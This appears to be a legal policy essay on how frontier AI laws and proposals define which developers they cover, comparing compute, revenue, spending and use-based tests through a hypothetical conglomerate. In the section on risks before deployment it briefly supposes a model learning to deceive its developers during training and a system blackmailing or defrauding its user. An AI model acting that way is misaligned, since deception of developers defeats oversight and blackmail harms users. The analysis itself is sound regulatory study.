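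The main attraction of compute thresholds for regulating conglomerates is that a model's training compute does not depend on who owns what. xAI's Grok 3 took the same number of operations to train whether xAI was a separate company, the owner of X or a subsidiary of SpaceX.

A compute threshold covers Northfield's frontier model whether the weights belong to Northfield Research, Northfield Cloud or the parent, even if the group's accounts don't reveal that the model exists. Keeping the model inside the group may not exempt it from European rules either. The European Commission regards a model as on the market even if a company only uses it internally, as long as that use is essential to a service the company provides to others. Using the model to handle insurance claims in Dublin would probably qualify.

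Compute thresholds identify models, but the law also has to identify a company to write the safety plan and pay any fines, and the compute figure is little help with that. If Northfield spread the run evenly over three subsidiaries, none of them would pass 10^26, and under a literal reading of SB 53 there would be a frontier model but no frontier developer. In the EU, notification is due before training begins, when the group may not have decided which company will sell the model in Europe and therefore which one is the provider. Northfield Research would be wise to notify the Commission anyway.

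### Capability from other sources

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that such models perform better when they have more computing power for each question, none of which counts as training compute. OpenAI also released o1-mini, a much smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics and was almost certainly trained with fewer than 10^26 operations. A few months later, o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in those subjects.

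This is a strong objection to using 10^26 as a measure of danger, but a weaker one if the threshold is meant to identify companies. No model had passed 10^26 when o1 came out, so the American threshold would have missed OpenAI entirely in 2024. The leading laboratories now train above it, so each of them is a frontier developer whatever smaller models it also releases. The companies it still misses are those that have only an efficient small model.

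Caputo argued in January 2025 that laboratories were gaining less from scaling up pretraining, the initial phase in which a model learns to predict text, and that laws based on the scale of pretraining would soon miss the most capable models. That forecast was premature, since training runs kept growing and the next month xAI released Grok 3, the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The legal objection still stands, because developers now improve their models by letting them reason for longer as well as by training them for longer, and the thresholds measure only training.

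Distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the answers of a large one, creates a similar gap. Suppose Northfield Research uses its frontier model to train a small one with 5 × 10^24 operations. Northfield Research is still a frontier developer in California, but the small model is not a frontier model, so the duties attached to each frontier model do not cover it. The result may be different in the EU, where the Commission treats a provider's later development of a model as part of the same model's life and cites distillation as one reason models are hard to tell apart. If an unrelated start-up bought access to Northfield's frontier model and distilled the same small model from it, the start-up would be below both thresholds and would have no large model of its own to bring it under the law. New York's RAISE Act originally covered distilled models, but the legislature removed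 that provision in March 2026, according to Maldonado's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*.

As algorithms improve, reaching a given level of capability takes less compute, so a fixed threshold misses more and more models that are as capable as those it once covered. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe an extreme case in which a developer uses a frontier model to discover a more efficient design and then trains an even more capable model with fewer than 10^26 operations. Legislators would have to decide whether the new model is covered because a frontier model helped design it. Developers are trying to automate much of their research, so this could soon be a practical problem.

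Falling prices cause the opposite problem by bringing smaller companies over the threshold. At two dollars per chip-hour, passing the EU's threshold costs about $11 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating 'systemic' AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that France and Germany pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on local firms.

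### What belongs in the count

When compute thresholds first appeared, pretraining was thought to take about 99% of a model's training compute, and it hardly mattered how a law treated the rest. By mid-2025, industry observers put the share of later training at 10% to 20%, according to Ball and Ramakrishnan, who list several questions that legislators would now have to answer:

- whether to include the computing that generates synthetic data, meaning training examples written by a model
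- whether to count operations twice when a run crashes and the developer repeats part of it
- whether to count a training technique that the developer tried on the model without success
- whether all use of a model counts as training if the model keeps learning after release

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) recommends counting almost all the compute a developer uses to produce a model, because companies could shift computing into any category that is exempt. The European Commission excludes more compute from its count.

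| Work | SB 53 | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | Counts | Counts | Counts, unless it serves only to reduce risk |
| Private synthetic data | Not mentioned | Counts, including discarded examples | Counts |
| Training the large model used for distillation | Not mentioned | Excluded | Counts |
| Failed experiments | Not mentioned | Excluded if only people learned from them | Count |
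| Tests for dangerous behaviour | Not mentioned | Excluded | Excluded if they serve only to reduce risk |

These choices can determine whether a model near a threshold crosses it. If Northfield's cluster crashed and lost a week of work, the lost operations alone would come to 1.5 × 10^25, more than the EU's entire threshold. The Commission's exclusions also leave room for avoidance. It does not count the computing used to generate publicly accessible synthetic data, so a developer could publish its data set to have that computing excluded. Casper and colleagues anticipate this kind of manoeuvre and suggest that regulators still count the computing behind anything the same developer released openly within the previous six months or so.

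Ball and Ramakrishnan fear that states will answer such questions differently, so that a model is covered in one state and not in another. The three state laws have so far converged on California's wording, which reduces this risk, but each state's courts and officials can still interpret the same words differently. Ball and Ramakrishnan also worry that companies will adjust their accounts to stay just under the threshold and that regulators will have to audit training runs to catch them. This concern is hard to dismiss. Toner and Fist drew a similar comparison with US financial rules, under which banks must report transactions above $10,000 and some customers split large sums into smaller ones.

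A group can also split its training across subsidiaries. The Commission prevents one version of this by adding together the training compute of models whose weights a developer has merged. Casper and colleagues treat legal entities in a formal partnership as one developer, so that they cannot stay under a threshold by passing a half-trained model between them. This would cover two unrelated firms with a contract, but it might not cover two Northfield subsidiaries that work together on their parent's instructions. A compute threshold, like a spending clause, should therefore cover affiliates too.

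Illinois may have solved the problem differently. The Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315*, as the state senate passed it, defines a developer as a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power that meets the technical specifications" in the definition. A court could take this to mean the computing power used to train the whole model, in which case each Northfield subsidiary that did part of the training would be a developer.

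### How many models are above the lines

Most published counts come from Epoch AI, a research group that maintains a database of notable models. Few developers disclose their training compute, so Epoch AI often estimates it from reported hardware and training time, or from the model's size and training data. When that information isn't available, it uses weaker evidence.

In February 2025, Grok 3 became the first model trained with more than 10^26 operations. Maldonado reports that Epoch AI projects about 30 notable models above that threshold by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

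Recent reports disagree on how many models exceed the EU's 10^25 threshold. In April 2026 Tech Jacks Solutions, a technology consultancy, reported that Epoch AI's database had 12 notable models above it. A month later, the firm's *Epoch AI May 7 Data* (2026) put the number above 30. Developers are unlikely to have released 18 such models in a few weeks, so the two reports probably counted models by different criteria. The Commission must publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, which should eventually give a firmer number.

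There are fewer counts of companies than of models. Ball and Ramakrishnan estimated in July 2025 that five to ten US firms were building frontier systems, but they did not tie the estimate to either threshold. One company can release several large models a year, so the number of regulated companies should grow more slowly than the number of models. In California, a large developer with ten frontier models can cover them all in one safety framework. An EU provider can reuse its copyright policy and some of its safeguards, but must draw up separate documentation and a separate risk assessment for each model. Growth in the number of models therefore adds more work in the EU than in California.

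### Why lawmakers chose a proxy

Compute thresholds use training compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* warns that rules built on two proxies can easily diverge from their purpose, particularly once companies have a reason to manage their compute figures. Testing directly for dangerous capabilities would avoid the first proxy.

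When the Biden administration chose 10^26 in 2023, Toner and Fist reported that there was no agreed set of capability assessments to write into law. Evaluators have since developed many tests, but under a capability trigger a developer has to test its model to find out whether the law applies. Every company with a general-purpose model would therefore bear the cost of testing, including the small firms that the law is meant to spare. The European Commission gave a similar reason for using compute in its definition of general-purpose models. It said it could not draw up a precise list of capabilities, and the many companies involved needed a criterion that was simple to check.

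Timing is another reason to use compute thresholds. Ball and Ramakrishnan oppose such thresholds but argue that frontier AI law should help governments gather evidence before dangerous abilities appear. A law that applied only after a developer had demonstrated such an ability would be too late for that.

### Keeping the line up to date

How well a fixed threshold holds up over time depends on its purpose. Toner and Fist distinguish two meanings of "frontier": the most advanced models of the moment, or any model above a certain level of risk. If legislators want to watch the most advanced models, 200 models above 10^26 in 2030 would be far too many, and the threshold should rise. If they believe that models trained at that scale are dangerous in themselves, the danger does not shrink when more companies build them, so the threshold should stay the same or even fall as algorithms improve.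 Maldonado assumes the first purpose in calling the projected count unintended. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) seems to reflect some of both purposes, since one of its findings acknowledges that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

The usual answer to the objection that compute thresholds become outdated is to revise them regularly. Casper and colleagues suggest reviewing the standards every three to six months. The Commission can change the EU's threshold without new legislation, and the AI Act requires it to do so when necessary to reflect the state of the art, but it has not yet done so. It planned to brief member states on an update in September 2025 and included a review of the threshold among its priorities for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*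 (2026). Bertuzzi's *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (2026) reported that in April 2026 the Commission had still not committed to a change, even though experts and governments had urged one and observers expected tens of models to pass the threshold within months.

In the US states, the threshold is part of the statute. SB 53 requires an annual reassessment, but the legislature would have to pass an amendment to change the threshold. An agency could change it faster, although agency rules are easier to challenge in court than a statute. SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have put 10^26 in the statute and let a state agency replace it from 2027.

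Raising or lowering a compute threshold cannot make it cover an efficient small model while exempting a wasteful large one. A capability trigger could do both. An early version of SB 1047 also covered any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Legislators later dropped this clause and added a minimum training cost, narrowing the definition. Maldonado wants Congress to have the Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a definition based on dangerous capabilities and update it regularly.

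The EU's arrangement seems the most workable of these. Compute determines who must notify, and it is easy to establish in advance. The Commission can then release a model from the heavier duties based on evidence about its capability, or designate a capable model that falls below the threshold. The presumption would work better if the Commission occasionally raised the threshold, because a start-up should not have to prove that an obviously unremarkable model is unremarkable.

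Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that any property of a model will serve for long, which is why they prefer a spending test.

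## Revenue and spending tests

A size test is based on the revenue or spending of the company that builds a model. California, New York and Illinois each combine a size test with a compute threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan would make a size test the main criterion instead of compute, so that the law covers a handful of large developers regardless of their models' characteristics.

### The case for regulating the firm

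The paper's first premise is that the danger comes from everything a developer does, and only partly from the properties of any one model. A foreign state might steal an algorithm and use it to train powerful models. A badly vetted employee might sabotage systems a laboratory relies on for safety, or its managers might quietly abolish the internal body meant to catch such problems. Models can also be dangerous in combination. In one of the paper's examples, a developer has a highly capable agent that lacks dangerous knowledge of biology and a much weaker model that has it. The risk arises when the two work together, so a rule about either model alone would not address it.

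The paper compares banks with drug companies. US law regulates drugs one at a time, because developing a drug takes years and what the manufacturer does after a pill leaves the factory seldom makes that pill riskier. The law supervises banks largely as institutions, because a failure in a bank's procedures can suddenly make a safe product dangerous. A developer that keeps changing its models, and uses them to build and monitor the next ones, looks more like a bank.

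I find this convincing as an argument about what a law should require, but it doesn't settle who should be covered.

A legislature could use training compute to identify developers and then regulate everything they do. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe such a hybrid, a law covering any developer with at least one model trained with more than 10^26 operations or at a cost of more than $100 million. This approach fits a conglomerate less well than a bank. Nearly all of a bank's procedures concern banking, but most of what Northfield does has nothing to do with its model, so legislators would still have to define which part of the group the law should cover.

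One premise for defining the regulated entity by company is that companies change more slowly than models, so the definition should need fewer amendments, and legislators without technical training can follow the changes that do happen. This is true of which companies lead, but much less true of their budgets. Press reports put OpenAI's loss for 2022 at about $540 million, and within three years it was spending many times that. A spending threshold that singled out the leaders in 2022 would be far too low to do so now.

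Dollar thresholds do work better than compute thresholds when prices fall. If chip rents fell by 30% a year, the cost of a 10^26 run would drop from $112 million to about $27 million in four years, and a compute threshold would cover companies a quarter of the size. A spending threshold would still exclude them. This supports the last premise, that a high enough size test exempts start-ups and lets a regulator with few technical staff focus on fewer companies.

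A spending test also avoids a perverse incentive. If a law applied only to models with dangerous abilities, developers would have a reason not to look for those abilities. A spending test removes that reason, but it gives developers a reason to book their AI costs as something else.

Ball and Ramakrishnan are more worried by the objection that their test covers too little. If dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, a law for the biggest spenders will miss many of the companies that matter. They reply that the biggest developers would still pose their own risks and need a law. They admit they have no very good answer for the other companies, and suggest investing heavily in protecting infrastructure against misuse.

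The $1 billion in their sample clause covers only spending on models trained on large and varied data, with the express or foreseeable aim of performing a wide range of intellectual tasks at or above the level of a typical person. Spending on software that plans routes for Northfield's vans would not count. The clause has no compute threshold, so a company could fall under it without finishing a frontier model.

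Few legislators have gone that far. A Michigan bill of 2025 comes closest because it relies on computing spending, with a main threshold of $100 million in twelve months. The enacted state laws and the main federal proposals keep a compute threshold and use financial tests to decide which companies have heavier duties, or to exempt small companies.

### Group revenue

Under SB 53, every frontier developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model and must tell the state about critical safety incidents. A developer whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million is a large frontier developer and must also write, publish and follow a safety framework. The threshold was $100 million in an earlier version of the bill, but legislators raised it.

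The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 covered developers that had spent more than $100 million on computing for frontier models. Amendments in March 2026 replaced this spending test with California's $500 million revenue threshold, which Illinois also uses. According to the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), OpenAI wants Congress to write the three state laws into federal law and then preempt the states. That would presumably make $500 million the national threshold.

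The revenue test rarely excludes a conglomerate. A group that can spend more than $100 million on one training run while making its money elsewhere will nearly always have $500 million in revenue. Northfield has 160 times that, so it could lose 99% of its revenue and still be a large frontier developer.

In practice, the test mainly distinguishes among independent laboratories. Suppose two laboratories train identical models on identical budgets and each sells $60 million of AI services. The one that Northfield owns must publish a safety framework, and the independent one does not have to. This difference can reasonably be defended, since Northfield can easily pay for the lawyers and engineers, and a rich parent should not be able to pass off its laboratory as a start-up. But the test measures the ability to pay, which has little to do with how dangerous the model is. It also gives conglomerates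 a small extra reason to hold minority stakes in laboratories, or to license their technology, instead of buying the laboratories.

Covering Northfield unnecessarily does little harm while the main duty is to publish a plan, because writing one costs little compared with training the model. The same mistake would do more harm under the bills now proposed in Congress. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes the MONITOR Act, introduced by Senator Adam Schiff, as a full licensing regime under which developers need approval before they release an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with sponsors from both parties, would put government evaluators inside AI companies and let officials limit how fast capabilities grow. If Congress attached powers like these to a group-revenue test, a retailer with one model and $60 million in AI sales could face the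 same supervision as OpenAI.

### Laboratories with no sales

A revenue test errs in the opposite direction when a laboratory is well funded but has little revenue. OpenAI reportedly had revenue of about $28 million in 2022. In March 2023 it released GPT-4, the most capable model at the time, yet a test based on the preceding year's revenue would have classed OpenAI as a small company.

This became the main objection to the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, a discussion draft by the Republican congressman Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. Its mandatory duties would fall mainly on large developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to McGuireWoods' *The Great American AI Act* (2026). The draft also has a lower revenue floor, which the state laws lack. A company would need more than $50 million in gross revenue to be a frontier developer at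 all, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. In California, a laboratory with no sales that trains a frontier model still has to report critical safety incidents. Under the draft, it would have had no duties as a frontier developer, and the draft's preemption clause could also have displaced the state laws, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026).

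The usual example is Safe Superintelligence, which Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded in 2024. It raised about $3 billion within a year and had no product on sale when investors valued it at $32 billion. A laboratory like this may not release a model until it has built a very powerful one, so the state would know the least about the company when it most needed to.

### AI revenue

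Anthropic (2026) proposed a different measure in June, in a framework written mainly for the US government. It would cover a developer that trains models with more than 10^25 operations and also meets one of two financial conditions:

- It earns more than $500 million a year in "AI-derived revenue", adjusted for inflation.
- It spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development.

The compute threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws, so it is mainly the dollar figures that exempt smaller companies.

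Counting only AI revenue stops a conglomerate's other businesses from making it count as large. It excludes Northfield's shop sales and insurance premiums, leaving the $60 million of AI services that Northfield Research sold to outsiders. But the framework doesn't define "AI-derived". Northfield Cloud earned $400 million by renting out AI data centres, and if that counts, the group's total rises to $460 million, $40 million below the threshold. Congress faced a similar problem in deciding which companies were mainly financial, and chose to test whether at least 85% of their revenue or assets related to finance.

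AI revenue also understates the importance of a model that a group keeps for itself. Northfield's insurance unit may use the model to handle every claim, and a failure there could harm many people. But because no outsider pays for the model, this use adds nothing to AI revenue.

The spending condition covers some of these groups. It also covers a well-funded laboratory with no sales, because a developer needs to meet only one of the two conditions. But the framework refers only to "AI developers" and has no rule about affiliates, so it has the same gap as Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause. Northfield would meet the condition only if a regulator added Northfield Cloud's spending to Northfield Research's.

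Anthropic earns nearly all its money from AI, so it loses nothing by proposing a test based on AI revenue instead of total revenue. It also wants fines to grow with a developer's global annual revenue, which for a conglomerate could be much larger than the AI revenue that brought it under the law.

### AI spending

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a new bill in July 2026, which LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists as referred to committee on 23 July. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) drops the revenue floor for frontier developers, so anyone who trains a model above 10^26 operations has some duties. Two higher tiers depend on money:

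- A large frontier developer had gross revenue of more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development.
- A very large frontier developer had gross revenue of more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion on AI development.

Both tiers count the developer and its affiliates together over the preceding 36 months. Every frontier developer must publish a report before it releases a new model and must report critical safety incidents. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, large developers must also publish a safety framework, undergo a yearly independent audit and register with the Commerce Department. Very large developers must also hire a licensed outside organisation to assess their safety measures continuously.

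Spread over three years, $1 billion is about $333 million a year, a third of the figure Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest. The long period also makes the test harder to avoid. Under a calendar-year test, Northfield could split its training between December and January and report $600 million in each year. Moving a bill by a month would not help for long under the FRONTIER Act, because the company must reapply the test on the first day of every month.

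The long period could delay coverage of a new laboratory, though. The FRONTIER Act counts only past spending, so a new laboratory with $5 billion in the bank would not count as large until it had spent its first billion, by which time it might already have trained its model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's clause covers a company that plans to spend $1 billion this year. Plans are harder to verify than past spending, but a laboratory of that size will have a board-approved budget and chip contracts, which a regulator could request.

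The bill counts what a company spends on developing, training, fine-tuning, modifying, securing or evaluating artificial intelligence. This is much broader than Ball and Ramakrishnan's definition because it includes every kind of AI. Spending on Northfield's fraud-detection and route-planning software would count toward the total, even though neither has anything to do with the frontier model. The bill's definition of affiliate, however, may be too narrow. It describes control "through an intermediary" but omits the usual reference to direct control, so on a literal reading a parent that owns its laboratory directly might not be an affiliate.

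*Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the new test because it reaches laboratories with modest revenue and enormous spending, and expects it to cover Safe Superintelligence. That may be too optimistic, because a developer must meet both conditions to count as large. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion but earned less than $50 million would have to report incidents, but would not have to register, write a safety framework or pay for an audit.

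The answer might even depend on the interest the laboratory earns on its savings. If Safe Superintelligence kept $3 billion in the bank at 4% interest, it would earn $120 million a year. Companies outside finance do not normally count interest as revenue in their accounts, but tax rules on gross receipts include it, and the bill does not define "gross revenues". Replacing "both" with Anthropic's "or" would remove the doubt, but it would also make every conglomerate with a frontier model large on its revenue alone. It would be simpler to delete the revenue condition and keep the spending one.

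Trahan has since revised the bill. Targeted News Service reported that she released a summary of the new version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, so the dollar figures above come from the July bill. The July bill would have stopped states from adding their own frontier safety duties. According to Hashim and colleagues, the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place, as do the MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act draft. A developer could therefore count as large in California because of its parent's revenue, but not under federal law, because it spends too little on AI.

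### Northfield under each test

Northfield's model is above the compute threshold in every law and proposal that has one. The financial tests give different results.

| Test | What it measures | Northfield's figure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | Group revenue above $500 million | $80 billion | Large |
| Great American AI Act draft, lowest tier | Revenue above $50 million | $60 million for Northfield Research alone | Covered |
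| Anthropic, revenue condition | AI revenue above $500 million | $60 million, or $460 million with data-centre rent | Not met |
| Anthropic, spending condition | AI research spending above $1 billion a year | $700 million and $500 million | Met only if the two companies count together |
| Ball and Ramakrishnan | General AI research spending above $1 billion a year | $700 million and $500 million | Met only if the two companies count together |
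| FRONTIER Act, large | Revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion, over 36 months | $2.5 billion of AI spending | Large |
| FRONTIER Act, very large | Revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, over 36 months | $2.5 billion of AI spending | Not very large |

The FRONTIER Act's result seems the most sensible. Northfield has to publish a safety framework and pay for an audit because it spends heavily on AI, and it avoids the strictest tier because it spends much less than the leading laboratories. Its $80 billion in revenue, including what the shops earn, affects neither result.

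### Allocating shared chips, staff and sales

Northfield comes with its figures ready-made, but a real group would have to work them out. Chips are the largest item. Suppose Northfield Cloud bought the 50,000 chips for $30,000 each, or $1.5 billion in total, used them for the 94-day training run and then rented them to outsiders. Its accountants could calculate the cost of the chips for that run in several ways:

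- The full purchase price is $1.5 billion.
- The market rent, at two dollars per chip-hour, is $226 million.
- If the chips last five years, 94 days' worth of their price is $77 million.

Adding the purchase price to Northfield Research's $700 million would put the group far above $1 billion, while adding the rent or the amount from the five-year method would leave it below.

The FRONTIER Act deals with part of this problem by counting amounts "paid or incurred" whether the company records them as a cost at once or over several years, so Northfield could not hide the purchase by depreciating it slowly. But the money must also be "attributable" to AI development. Northfield could argue that only 94 days of a chip's five-year life belong to the training run, and arrive at $77 million again.

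Adding up affiliates' spending can also overstate the total. If Northfield Research pays Northfield Cloud $226 million to use the chips, and Northfield Cloud has already paid the manufacturer $1.5 billion for them, adding the two amounts counts some of the chips' cost twice. Consolidated accounts exclude such internal payments, and although the bill has no rule that does so, a regulator would probably read one into it.

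Such figures can differ widely, as they do for DeepSeek. The company reported that the final training run of its V3 model cost about $5.6 million at rental prices, excluding earlier research and experiments. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek and the hedge fund High-Flyer had spent about $1.6 billion on servers. DeepSeek would look tiny if only the training run counted, but the server spending would put it over the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for a large developer if High-Flyer is an affiliate and its chips count as AI development spending.

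Staff costs are easier, because companies already have to divide them up for tax. To claim the US research credit, a company works out the share of each employee's time spent on qualifying research, and if it is at least 80%, the company may count the whole salary. A frontier AI law could use the same rule for engineers who maintain both a shopping website and a training cluster. Pay in shares is harder, because it can be a large part of a researcher's income and costs the company no cash. Counting it as an amount "paid or incurred" could add hundreds of millions of dollars to a laboratory's total.

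Revenue is the hardest to divide because groups sell AI together with other products. Google used to charge businesses about $20 extra per user each month for Gemini in its office software. In January 2025 it included Gemini in the ordinary subscription and raised the price by about $2. Customers who had been paying extra got much the same product, but the revenue traceable to AI from each of them fell by about 90%.

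Accounting rules split a bundle's price in proportion to what each part would cost separately. Suppose Northfield's shops sold a $20 monthly membership that included free delivery, worth $15 alone, and an AI assistant, worth $10 alone. The assistant's share would be 10/25 of the price, or $8 a month. With five million members, that share would come to $480 million a year, enough with the $60 million from Northfield Research to pass Anthropic's $500 million. But Northfield sets the assistant's separate price, and if it offered the assistant free to everyone, the AI share of the membership would be zero.

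The choice of method matters little for the largest groups. Alphabet spends so much on AI that it would exceed every spending threshold under any method. The choice matters more for groups nearer the thresholds, such as the Chinese phone and car maker Xiaomi and the delivery company Meituan, which both develop their own language models. For these groups, a regulator needs a default rule. The most practical one would be to presume that all of the group's consolidated spending on AI chips and data centres went on AI development, and let the company prove how much went on something else. The company has the records, and would usually produce them only if they would take it below the threshold.

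Despite these problems, spending is the better measure for a conglomerate. An auditor can check spending on chips, electricity and salaries against invoices from outsiders, while AI revenue depends on prices the group sets for itself.

### Updating the figures

SB 53 does not adjust its $500 million revenue threshold for inflation, and as with the compute threshold, only the legislature can change it. Anthropic would adjust its revenue figure for inflation, though apparently not its $1 billion spending figure. At 3% a year, inflation would reduce the real value of $500 million by about 11% in four years, which is small compared with the growth in AI companies' revenue. Anthropic's proposal that a government agency review the criteria at least once a year matters more. Procedural and judicial safeguards would limit the agency's discretion.

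The FRONTIER Act would require a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to review the compute, revenue and spending thresholds at least every two years and publish the reasons for each decision. A change would take effect no sooner than 180 days after the final rule. The Under Secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them.

That limit protects companies from a regulator that wants to widen its reach, but it conflicts with the bill's instructions. The Under Secretary must set each threshold so that it covers the developers whose activities present catastrophic risk and no others, accounting for more efficient algorithms and hardware and for changes in the cost of training. Greater efficiency often justifies a lower threshold. If a developer could build a dangerous model for $300 million, the threshold would need to be lowered, but the Under Secretary would have no power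 to do so and Congress would have to pass an amendment.

Occasionally raising the threshold would be enough to keep up with the leading companies, whose spending has mostly risen, but not to cover every company that can build a dangerous model. An agency that can raise or lower the threshold, with a deadline for each review and a right of appeal for newly covered companies, would serve either aim.

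## Activity tests

A spending test depends on accountants who can separate a group's AI costs from all its other costs. Legislators could avoid much of that work by basing the law on what a company does, whatever its size and whatever else it sells. But people use the phrase "activity test" for three different things:

- A use rule applies to anyone who uses AI for a particular purpose, such as screening job applicants, approving loans or recommending medical treatment.
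- A development rule applies to anyone who trains a frontier model.
- A share test measures how much of a company's business a particular activity makes up, usually as a percentage of its revenue or assets.

At Northfield, a rule on using AI to handle insurance claims would cover the insurance unit, and a rule on developing AI would cover Northfield Research. A test based on AI's share of the group's business would probably leave out the whole group, because that share is tiny.

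### The case for use rules

The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) surveyed AI bills in the US states and found that most do not regulate the building of models. In *Regulate AI Use, Not AI Development*, Perault (2025), who works for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI start-ups, argues that this is the right approach, partly on historical grounds. In Perault's account, lawmakers have usually regulated what people do with a technology and not how it is made. There is no general law on building computers, for example, but someone who commits a crime with one is liable for the crime. Similarly, Congress put no duties on the protocols that carry web pages and email, but the websites and applications that relied on them had to obey the law.

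Perault adds that the laws on fraud, civil rights and deceptive trade practices contain no exception for AI. Enforcing them may require technical training for prosecutors and better coordination among agencies, but not new duties for developers. Duties on developers also favour large companies, which can assign dozens of lawyers and engineers to compliance. Willison (2024) quotes a similar argument from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, who is not writing on behalf of investors. The maker of a web browser or a word processor cannot guarantee that every user will use it harmlessly. Howard expects that if makers of such general tools were liable for misuse, only big businesses with well-funded legal teams would make them. He would regulate risky uses instead, in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice.

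A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that a regulator certifying a model before release would have to anticipate every task, tool and setting, including tools that do not exist yet. It proposes that regulators evaluate AI continuously in real use, much as they oversee people who drive or practise medicine.

A use rule is attractive for a conglomerate because nobody has to work out the group's structure. If Northfield's insurance unit unlawfully rejects claims, the insurer is liable, whether its model came from Northfield Research or from a start-up. The insurer already has a licence and a regulator. The rule applies regardless of which sister company owned the chips or whose trademark is on the model, and it also applies to a small insurer that rents the same model.

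### How broad a use rule can become

Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that use rules are as light as supporters suppose. Their main example is HB 1709, a bill the Texas legislature considered until mid-March 2025. Legislators proposed its framework in at least a dozen states. The bill would have covered companies that develop, distribute or use AI, except those the federal Small Business Administration classes as small. Covered companies would have had to write risk management plans and "algorithmic impact assessments" for any AI system that made a decision with a material effect on a consumer's access to a job, on their access to services such as banking, insurance or healthcare, or on the terms of those services.

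The word "decision" was too broad because it covered any step with a material effect on the outcome. A business that advertised a job on social media might need an impact assessment, because the platform's algorithm chooses who sees the advertisement. It might need another if a language model helped to draft the job description. Ball and Ramakrishnan use the example of a small business, which the bill's exemption would probably have protected, but the same reasoning applies to Northfield and its warehouse jobs. Northfield would have to rely on a judge to reject the literal reading as absurd.

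This is mostly an objection to one bill's drafting. A rule limited to the final decision on a loan or a claim would cover far less, and Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that impact assessments might be reasonable there. Texas later passed a much narrower law, HB 149, which took effect in January 2026 and mainly prohibits building or using AI to intentionally cause certain harms, such as unlawful discrimination.

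Even with better drafting, it is difficult to choose the uses in advance, because a general-purpose model can do things that no legislator has thought of. A rule about the proper way to do a job also tends to preserve current practice. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect heavy paperwork to move decisions about AI up to senior management, although new technologies usually spread faster when many people can experiment with them. This would affect groups with many lines of business most. Northfield could need assessments for insurance prices, claims and hiring, each approved by head office, while an independent laboratory makes few such decisions about consumers itself.

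### Risks that arise before anyone uses the model

A more basic objection to relying on use rules is that some harm can happen, or become unavoidable, during training. A model might learn to deceive its developers while they are still training it, and the businesses that later use it would be unlikely to notice. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that a use rule makes little sense when the danger is that the system will blackmail or defraud its own user. Use rules also would not apply if someone copied the weights from Northfield Cloud's servers the week after training ended, because no sister company would have used the model yet.

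The hammer comparison fails here because a hammer is harmless while it is still in the factory. US law requires a license to manufacture explosives, whoever buys them, partly because they can explode in the factory before any are sold.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists tasks that only the developer could take primary responsibility for, such as checking the training data for hidden weaknesses, making the model resist attempts to get around its safeguards, and giving the government a copy to test before release. An insurer cannot do any of these for a model it rents. Ball considers even good rules on how AI is used insufficient for frontier AI, but doesn't oppose them.

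Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) combines the two kinds of rule. Existing law, amended where necessary, would cover everyday products such as chatbots. A new body, funded by the industry and overseen by a federal agency, would set safety standards for companies that have developed a frontier model. The body could start with the 10^26 threshold and would later replace it with a standard based on dangerous capabilities. This division suits Google because most of what Alphabet sells would stay under ordinary law, but it is sensible for any conglomerate.

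Its timing is weaker. Companies would join once they "have developed" a frontier model, so a first-time developer might have no obligations to the new body during the training run. Members would confirm their compliance before releasing a materially new model. If Northfield used its model only in its insurance and logistics units and never released it, it might never have to give that confirmation, although the yearly audits would continue. SB 53 applies earlier, because it also covers anyone who has "initiated" the training.

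Gondwe (2026), in *Google's AI Governance Plan Draws the Boundaries of What Counts as Harm*, criticises the other half of the plan. Existing laws generally require a specific act, an identifiable victim and a responsible institution, whereas AI can spread one harm over several companies and many small decisions. If Northfield's insurer rejects a person's claim, that person at least knows whom to sue, but the fault may lie with Northfield Research. An insurer that had rented the model from an unrelated developer could try to recover its losses from that developer, but a parent company has little reason to let one subsidiary sue another. A use rule may therefore put less pressure on a laboratory inside a group than on an independent supplier.

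### Activities and firms in financial regulation

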